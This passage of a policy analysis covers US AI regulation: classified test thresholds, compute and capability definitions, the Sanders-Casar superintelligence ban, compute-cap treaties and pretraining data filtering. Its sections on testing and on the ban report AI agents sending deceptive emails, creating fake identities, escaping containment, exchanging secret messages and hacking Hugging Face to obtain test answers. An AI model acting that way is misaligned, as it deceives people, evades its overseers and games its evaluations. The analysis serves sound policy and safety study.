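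In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework. The framework was still secret the next day, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question.

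A classified threshold also creates a problem inside the companies. Engineers without a security clearance can't lawfully learn what score makes a model covered, so the people training a model may not know when it becomes covered, and their managers can't plan a release date with confidence. The order partly addresses this by letting a developer ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, but a developer has no reason to ask unless it already suspects that the model might qualify.

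The usual reason for keeping a test secret is that developers could otherwise train a model on the questions, or teach it to score just below the threshold. This is a strong argument for hiding the questions, but a much weaker one for hiding the threshold and the results. Universities keep exam questions secret but still tell candidates what score they need to pass. A developer who knew the threshold could aim just below it, but would have to do so without seeing the questions.

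The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision. Involving the centres would catch some technical errors, but it would not tell the public or a small developer what the threshold is.

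### What a test can establish

Applying a legal category defined by capability requires measuring capability, whether the law describes it in words or with a score. LawAI notes that developers generally can't measure what a model can do until they have trained it. A capability definition can therefore govern a model's release but not its training.

Legislators can partly solve this by using compute to decide which models to test, and developers can test unfinished versions. The American framework appears to favor later testing. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Late versions show more accurately what customers will get, but by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

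Testing can also be dangerous. Nolan reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safety filters. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack, so testers may underestimate what a criminal could do with the model.

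#### Failing a test does not prove that a model is safe

If a model completes an attack once, it can do it. If it fails ten times, it may still be able to. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each try, and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − 0.95^n

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
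| 59 | 95% |
| 200 | More than 99.9% |

A tester who stops after 10 attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures and may conclude that the model can't break in. If each attempt costs $500, a gang can make 59 for $29,500 and will probably get in. However, failed attempts may alert the victim, which the formula doesn't account for.

Whether a model can complete an attack depends on its tools and its user's skill as well as the number of attempts. A model may do better if it has a program for scanning networks, more time for each step, or a human expert who tells it when it is on the wrong track. Testers can't try every combination, and users may find a better one after release. So a rule that covers any model that "can" complete an attack should also specify the tools, the number of attempts, the budget, and whether testers remove the safeguards first.

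The 2023 order's phrase about easy modification was an attempt to deal with this. It concerns what someone could get a model to do with a little work, which is the right question for misuse. A fixed test protocol is easier to enforce, but it measures only what the model did under that protocol. A regulator could combine the two approaches by covering any model that shows the capability in the test, while keeping the power to cover a model that doesn't if better evidence appears later.

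#### Small samples near the threshold

A model can also score above or below a threshold by luck. In the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, the older version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6. If a law covered models that succeed at least half the time, these scores would exempt the older version and cover the newer one. But a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60% for the older version and from about 31% to 83% for the newer one. Both intervals include 50%, so ten attempts are too few to establish whether either version meets the threshold.

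More attempts would narrow the intervals. Alternatively, the law could exempt a model only if it is clearly below the line, so the developer would bear the consequences of an uncertain result. That is reasonable if being covered only means more testing, but harder to defend if it means the developer can't release the model.

#### Standards that move with the frontier

The meaning of "state-of-the-art" also changes whenever someone releases a better model, which is a problem for a rule that relies on it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones and calls the term a "moving relative benchmark". Suppose a rule covers every model within 10 points of the best score on some test. If the best model scores 80, a model that scores 75 is covered. If the best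 model a year later scores 95, the model that scores 75 becomes exempt, although it is as good at hacking as before.

A legislature can avoid this by fixing the level of performance. LawAI describes a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute "in 2024". A later version narrowed the bill by dropping the performance test and adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. But ordinary models will eventually pass any fixed level, and the law will then cover almost all models unless someone raises the level.

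A moving standard is reasonable if the purpose is to examine what nobody understands yet. LawAI compares this with American chemicals law, which singles out substances that are not on an official list, because regulators do not yet know their risks. A model could likewise leave the category once regulators were familiar with it. But a familiar model can still be dangerous, for example if regulators know that it can help a novice make a virus.

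Whether the standard should be fixed or rise as models improve probably depends on the danger. A moving standard makes some sense for cyber capabilities, because an older model becomes less useful to criminals as defenders use newer ones to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. For biological weapons the standard should be fixed, since the release of a better model doesn't make people less vulnerable to smallpox.

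#### Who interprets the words

If an American statute covers models with "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, an agency will need to turn the phrase into a test, and a developer may challenge that test in court. LawAI gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the term ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable.

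Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. They decide which reading is better, and could reject an agency's interpretation of "high levels of performance". Congress can reduce this risk by expressly giving an agency the power to define the term and update the definition. A compute threshold written into a statute measures danger badly, but it leaves much less room for dispute about what the law means.

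### The same model under each definition

A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions differ. Small, the distilled model, has 30 billion weights and was trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose it can complete the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as Mythos Preview did, but is poor at biology and has shown no tendency to evade control. Its developer has 15 employees and $5 million in annual revenue, and plans to publish the weights.

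For comparison, suppose that a model called Large was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and is a good general assistant but has no dangerous capability. Its developer earns $2 billion a year and offers only hosted access to the model.

| Definition | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, capability wording | Covered | Not covered |
| 2023 order, reporting threshold | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered |
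| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14409, as written | Unknown, because the threshold is classified | Probably not covered |
| 2026 framework, as reported | Not covered | Probably not covered |

Only the capability wording of the 2023 order clearly covers Small, which has tens of billions of weights, works in many contexts and is strong at offensive cyber operations. If the developer distilled the same ability into a model with 8 billion weights, that model would fall outside the definition, even though more people could run it on their own machines. The definition was supposed to describe the danger directly, but its size requirement was a second proxy for danger. Small's developer would have had nothing to report anyway, because the model used less than 2% of the compute in the reporting threshold.

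SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude Small because it was trained with too little compute, and neither counts the compute used to train its teacher. Without the compute condition, the two would treat some attacks differently. If a gang directed Small through an attack step by step, SB 53 would not count the attack, because its weapons pathway does not include hacking and humans supervised the attack. The FRONTIER Act probably would, if a court accepted that Small was providing help with a cyber weapon. If the gang let Small run unattended, both would count the attack, provided that it did enough damage.

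The results change again if the small company makes its model by fine-tuning a published copy of Large. SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with later modifications, so the new model would exceed 10^26 operations and be a frontier model. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. The small company would therefore probably have no duties under SB 53.

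Executive Order 14409 comes closest to the right test for Small, because it is based on how good the model is at hacking. Nobody outside the government can say whether Small's score would be high enough. The reported framework leaves out open models, so the score would be irrelevant. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett also report this exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). If the weights stayed private, Small would still have to count as state-of-the-art to be covered, and by late 2026 a model that only matched Mythos Preview might not.

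One defence of the exemption is that the framework depends on cooperation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer describes it as a way for companies to work with the government before release, and says it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. He is right that a voluntary American review can't do much about Chinese laboratories, but that doesn't justify exempting an American company that is willing to take part. Testing before release also matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can undo their release.

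It is unclear whether the exemption helps the companies it spares. Nolan reports that some of them aren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some people fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Others expect the exemption to help open developers catch up, since they will face fewer obstacles. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies.

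To regulate models like Small, regulators would need a way to find them without testing every small model in the country. If they already know that a model is dangerous at hacking, they could require anyone who distills it, by training a student model on its outputs, to test the student for that ability before release. This would be much cheaper than a full set of tests because the testers would know what to look for. New York has already dropped its provision on distilled models, so the idea may meet resistance. It would also depend on developers honestly reporting where their training data came from, and a company that had distilled a rival's model without permission would have a good reason to lie.

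## Which AI systems and training runs would be banned outright?

Most American definitions of a dangerous model determine who has to file a report or run a test, so a definition that is slightly too broad only wastes time and money. A few proposals would forbid anyone to build certain systems, and an overbroad definition in one of these bans could send a researcher to prison. Some of the bans depend on what a system can do. Others set a compute cap, a limit on training compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence.

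### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. A system would qualify if it can beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

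The bill also bans some systems that are not superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The definition gives six examples, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the developer's own company.

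The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so a president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

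According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The destruction would be difficult to confirm, because an official who watches a company delete a file of weights cannot easily prove that no other copy exists.

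People who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution. Reason reports that the criminal penalties would also apply to reckless violations. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer who suspected that a model had a banned trait but carried on without checking could be guilty.

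The sponsors' main argument is about loss of control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, from Axios, adds that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

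The incident is good evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own agents, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, since better containment and monitoring might also have prevented it. The sponsors answer that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have taken no meaningful steps to act on their promises to pause or stop development if their safeguards fell behind.

### Would the definition cover current models?

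When the sponsors first announced the bill on 3 September, they defined "superintelligence" more broadly. Their summary applied the term to any system that could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a human at most intellectual work. If he was right, Astra already met the sponsors' definition of superintelligence.

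Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with or how to count tasks. Suppose a regulator lists 100 cognitive tasks and tests a model on them.

| Compared with | Tasks on which the model is at least as good | Tasks on which it is better |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 95 | 90 |
| A typical professional in the field | 70 | 55 |
| The best expert in the field | 30 | 15 |

Under the wording of 3 September, this model is superintelligent if the regulator compares it with a typical adult or professional. It might be superintelligent even compared with the best experts, because 30 very different tasks could be "a broad range". The bill as introduced requires the model to be better at most tasks, so it still qualifies if compared with a typical professional, but not with the best expert. But if the regulator replaced five of the tasks that the model does better than a typical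 professional with five that it does worse, the model would no longer be better at most of the tasks on the list.

The leading models of late 2026 are uneven in much the same way. They do very well on written biology tests and simulated network attacks, but Claude Mythos 5.2 scored poorly for feasibility when experts used it on biological research problems. Honest experts could therefore testify on either side in a trial. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, makes a similar complaint in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He calls the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" and worries that authoritarians could game its rules.

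The sponsors almost certainly have something narrower in mind, probably a system that outperforms even the best people at nearly everything and can act on its own. Sanders described his target as a mind "smarter than any human" that could operate independently, beyond human control. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. The change from "match or exceed" to exceeding, and from "a broad range" to "most", brings the bill closer to this narrower meaning, but the reported definition still doesn't require a system to outperform the best humans or to be able to act independently.

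An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines superintelligence more tightly, though it would make the government test for it rather than ban it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a system qualifies only if it can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and potentially modify itself to get around human control. A model that only answers questions would not meet the first condition, however good its answers were. The Sanders and Casar bill needs at least as much precision because it carries prison sentences.

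### The ban on precursor traits

Even a perfect definition of superintelligence might barely change what the bill prohibits, because current models already show some of the precursor traits. Reason and Roll Call between them identify at least five.

| Banned trait | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | AI use inside Anthropic has sped up the improvement of its models |
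| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons |
| Deceiving humans | Models, mainly Mythos 5, created fake identities and sent deceptive emails during British security tests |
| Modifying its own functions | Unclear: an agent can rewrite the software it runs in, but this may not count |

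The evidence for the first trait comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Reason, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw existing models, citing the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. A defender of the bill could reply that a model automates "the process" of AI research only if it does nearly all of it, and that people still do much of it today. That is a reasonable reading of the research trait, but it doesn't address the traits covering hacking and weapons.

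The sponsors have described the traits in different ways. Stan notes that the sponsors' section-by-section summary describes self-modification as a warning sign, which suggests monitoring. But Casar presented the provision to reporters as a ban. If Reason's reading of the text is right, the bill would in effect ban many current frontier models until their developers removed the traits. Some supporters may want that, but the public would get little idea of it from the bill's title.

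The three invented models used earlier show how the trait ban differs from the pause. Large and Medium were both trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the pause would cover them even if they could do nothing dangerous. Small used less than a fifth of that amount, so the pause would not cover it. But if Small can break into a company network, the trait ban would make building it a crime, and possibly keeping a copy as well. A university that had downloaded Small to study it would then possess a banned system.

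Like other rules based on proven dangerous properties, a trait ban gives developers a reason not to test their models. The liability for recklessness only partly solves this problem, because it requires developers to deal with serious risks they know about, and those who don't look for risks may not know about them.

Casar has since proposed, in a November interview, a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would target recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The existing bill uses that term once and does not define it. A definition would have to distinguish a system that improves itself from a company whose engineers use AI to write code, a practice that METR's estimate suggests is already speeding up research considerably.

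### A permanent ban or a conditional one

Marcus supports a new federal agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and applies only to the United States. He also thinks it focuses too much on hypothetical risks and neglects the harm AI is doing now.

Other proposed bans would lift once developers met a safety condition. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that statement. Aguirre would let developers keep building narrow tools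 and systems well below the frontier in software development, cyber operations and autonomy. They could build anything more capable only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee it.

Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, but under the bill a company that solved the safety problem would have to persuade Congress to do so. Under Aguirre's wording, the company could take its evidence to a technical body instead, which gives companies a reason to work on the problem. A conditional ban could still turn out to be almost as strict as a permanent one, because nobody yet has a test that gives high assurance about how a very capable system will behave.

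The bill has some support inside the industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026.

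### Why some proposals cap compute instead

A capability ban is hard to enforce before training because officials cannot test a system that does not exist yet, and once a developer has trained it, the ban has already failed. Anyone who fears training itself, and not just release, therefore needs a limit that inspectors can apply beforehand, such as a cap on training compute. American state laws also set compute thresholds, but crossing those only triggers duties, while a cap makes training above the limit illegal.

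Sanders had already proposed a cruder physical limit in March 2026, with a bill that would ban the construction of new AI data centres. The ban would cover facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, and any facility with a peak load above 20 megawatts that uses liquid cooling or high-performance server racks (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026).

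Inspectors can check electricity use without access to the company's secrets. But if each H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 20 megawatts is enough for about 14,000 chips, which could train Large in 200 days. Existing data centres could also still be used to train any model under the moratorium, while new ones would be blocked even if they were used only to answer customers' questions.

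Proposals to cap training compute date back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a draft treaty. Its members would agree that nobody should create human-level AI or superintelligence until the international community was confident of controlling it. The preamble lists two sources of danger, uncontrolled AI systems and human misuse.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

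Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, proposed a more detailed version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to prevent human extinction by a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human goals), as well as geopolitical instability and misuse. A coalition of states would limit the size of training runs and restrict some kinds of research, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and compliance checks.

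The treaty sets two limits on training runs, both measured in total training FLOP. Runs below the lower limit, the Monitored Threshold, need no approval and are not monitored. The treaty requires monitoring for runs between the limits and prohibits runs above the higher one. Monitoring the middle range gives inspectors some warning, because a developer that wants to cheat will probably have to do smaller, monitored runs first.

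Enforcing a limit on training runs requires knowing where the chips are. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so under the treaty officials would track new chips from the source to make sure nobody smuggled them out of monitored facilities. The coalition would also use export controls to keep AI chips, and the materials and machines for making them, away from countries that stayed outside. It would put further pressure on those countries with sanctions and visa bans.

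Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, starting with whether the facility was running existing models for users or training new ones. The two often look different, because thousands of chips in a large pre-training run exchange updates constantly for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day.

But training is becoming harder to distinguish from running a model for customers. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model produces a huge number of answers and the developer rewards the good ones. Most of the computing goes into producing answers, as it does when a model serves customers, so an inspector who measured only how busy the chips were could easily confuse the two.

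The most unusual part of the treaty is its limits on research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on AI algorithms that advances towards superintelligence, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify, which might include methods for training a model on scattered, untracked computers. They describe these limits as narrowly targeted, but the limits would be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips. People who value scientific freedom would also object strongly, since a government would have to tell mathematicians and computer scientists which questions not to investigate.

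Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) relies more on hardware. The United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing would set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those in charge of the hardware would report their AI computation to their own government and to the agency, and the hardware would eventually send these figures directly to the agency. The agency and its member states would agree on computation limits, and these limits would then have the force of law. Members would get technical help with managing their AI systems, while export controls would keep high-end chips from non-members.

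Aguirre's plan covers running models as well as training them, which matters because a developer can often make up for less training by using more computation for each answer. A treaty that capped only training would not stop anyone with enough chips from doing this.

### How long a fixed cap would last

A cap that never changes gets weaker every year, because researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. Suppose a treaty sets a cap of 10^24 FLOP in order to prevent an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to produce. The gap is 100-fold. If training becomes k times as efficient each year, the compute needed after t years is 10^26 ÷ k^t. The cap stops working when this falls to 10^24, which gives:

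t = log(100) ÷ log(k)

| Yearly gain in efficiency (k) | Years until the cap fails | Extra years from a cap 10 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If training efficiency doubles every nine months, as in the research that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, k is about 2.5. That estimate dates from before AI did much of the work of improving algorithms. If efficiency now doubled every four and a half months, k would be about 6.3 and the cap would last half as long. METR's estimate makes this a reasonable possibility to plan for, though METR measured how fast models were improving at tasks, which also depends on how much compute Anthropic used.

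Epoch AI's *capabilities index* combines the trend in models' abilities with data on their training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. On this index, the best models improve each year by about as much as the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A compute cap would stop the gains from larger training runs, but not those from better software.

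Putting the falling price of using AI into the formula would make the cap look weaker than it is, because prices can fall even when training a model takes as many operations as before. A company may halve its prices because chips have become cheaper, because it serves more customers at once or because it accepts a smaller profit.

The calculation also helps explain why the treaty limits research. At k = 3, the cap lasts 4.2 years, and a cap 1,000 times lower would last 10.5 years. If restrictions on research cut k from 3 to 1.5, the original cap would last 11.4 years. Slowing research could therefore extend the cap's life more than lowering the cap 1,000-fold, if the restrictions worked.

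Even with no new research, a developer may be able to save compute by training a model to learn from existing ones, which is called distillation. If this cuts the compute by a factor of 10, as Pistillo and Villalobos think possible, the gap in the example shrinks to 10-fold at once and closes in 2.1 years at k = 3. A treaty would have to control access to existing models or set its cap lower to allow for them. But some improvements may work only in large training runs, or may need large experiments to discover. A cap would then slow the research that erodes it and last longer than the formula suggests.

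Aguirre's plan lets the agency lower its compute cap as algorithms improve, but a lower cap means policing much smaller operations. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 234 H100 chips running at half their top speed for 100 days, and costs around $1.1 million in rent. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, the agency would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP after five years. Eight of the same chips could reach that in a month, for about $11,000. No inspectorate could watch everyone who can afford that, so lowering the cap would only delay the spread of an ability.

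### OpenAI's proposal to limit ability directly

A limit on what models achieve would not erode in this way. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal is much closer to Aguirre's conditional wording than to a permanent ban, and it would begin as an agreement among companies rather than a law.

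The yardstick they suggested is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is an attractive measure because prediction improves smoothly with more training. It also accounts for better algorithms, because it measures the trained model rather than the computing used to train it.

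Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while building a far more capable agent. The agents that worry Sanders and Casar are dangerous because of what they do, which perplexity hardly measures.

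### Can anyone verify a ban?

Some violations would be easy to find. Training Large takes about 28,000 H100 chips, which need roughly 39 megawatts of electricity. A government can spot a building of that size in satellite images and ask the power company about it. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 234 chips and about a third of a megawatt. Those chips could sit unnoticed among the ordinary servers of a medium-sized company, so inspectors have to track the chips themselves to find runs that small.

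Recording each new chip as it leaves the factory would also miss the chips sold before the treaty, which are already spread around the world. Members would have to declare these, and a government that wanted a secret reserve would understate its total. This gap would matter less as old chips wore out and newer ones outperformed them, but the cap would erode over the same years, helping any government that cheated.

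A developer could also split one large training run into several that each stay below the cap, starting each run from the weights the last one produced. Regulators could address this by counting all the compute that has gone into a model, as the European Commission's guidelines largely do. Inspectors would then need to know each model's training history as well as how the chips are currently being used.

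A ban on capabilities is still harder to verify, because inspectors would have to test a model that its developer might be hiding, and failing to find a banned capability would not prove that the model lacked it. For this reason, the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is easier to enforce than the bill's permanent ban, although the pause covers far more models.

### Rival states

The most common objection to a ban is that other countries will keep developing the banned systems. Marcus calls a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does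 not address what other countries would do.

The United States could use its lead to negotiate. The bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban, with export controls as one tool. If foreign developers rely partly on distilling American models, an American pause would slow them too. This could give diplomats some time, but nobody knows how much. China makes AI chips of its own, so the threat to withhold chips is weaker against China than against most countries.

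Whether rival governments would sign depends on what they think they would win. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a country that keeps control of its system, and that losing control costs it 1,000. If p is the probability of losing control, the expected value of winning is:

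100(1 − p) − 1,000p

This is positive only if p is below about 9%. A leader who puts the risk at 2% will want to race, and one who puts it at 20% should prefer that nobody build the system. The argument over a treaty is therefore largely about the risk of losing control, on which experts disagree.

A unilateral ban is harder to defend, even at 20%. If the rival goes ahead, the country with the ban gives up the prize and still faces the risk of disaster. It gains only if its restraint delays the rival or makes an agreement more likely. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement would be less ambitious than a ban, but it would give both governments practice in checking each other.

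### Lost benefits

A ban would also deprive people of useful things, and how much they would lose depends heavily on its design. The draft treaty distinguishes using existing models from training new ones, so hospitals and businesses could presumably keep the tools they already had. The Sanders and Casar bill might take some of those tools away, because it forbids anyone to possess a system with a precursor trait. For example, a model that finds software flaws for a bank's security team could be illegal because of that ability.

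Supporters of a ban reply that medicine and science can advance with specialised systems. Aguirre's wording explicitly allows narrow tools, but a low compute cap might not, because it limits the size of a training run whatever its purpose. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, so a cap at that level would rule out training a larger one, even for designing medicines.

Exempting narrow tools makes sense if the danger is loss of control, because a program that only designs molecules is unlikely to escape human control. It makes less sense if the danger is misuse, because MegaSyn, a narrow tool, proposed thousands of toxic molecules within hours.

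## Which capabilities would be removed, or kept for approved users?

Outright bans on powerful models are still only proposals. Meanwhile, developers build the models and try to keep dangerous abilities out of them, or at least away from people who would misuse them. Most of these methods stop working once outsiders have a model's weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

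A model is unlikely to explain something it never learned, so a developer can remove hazardous documents before training. These documents are hard to find among hundreds of millions of harmless ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough public test of this method. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

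The researchers had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents related to a standard test of weapons-relevant biology. Their strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, they also tried a gentler version, in which a small classifier checked each flagged document before it was removed. The strict filter removed 9.36% of the documents in that stage and the gentler one removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

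The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the biology questions when they weren't shown a list of options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, as someone might do to restore the knowledge after downloading the weights. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, over ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards broke down quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

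That result is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip per hour, and used about 1/1,800 of the original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good text, since the test and its documents cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering is a fair defence against amateurs but a weak one against a state weapons programme, which already employs people who could write the documents.

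A filtered model can still use dangerous information that the user supplies or that it finds with a search tool. The team reduced this problem by adding a second safeguard, but none of their combinations withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it documents containing the information. They argue that someone who already has the documents gets little extra help from a model, though a novice may still need help to apply them.

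Later work has tried to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a method that alternates normal training with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. In a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. But the study used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and both this model and the ones in *Deep Ignorance* are tiny by 2026 standards. There is some reason to expect filtering to work on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens because throwing out a whole document for one bad passage wastes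 good text.

Biology is well suited to filtering training data because the dangerous facts are specialised and appear in few documents. The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the usual safeguard for such models, but before that study nobody had tested how much fine-tuning it could withstand.

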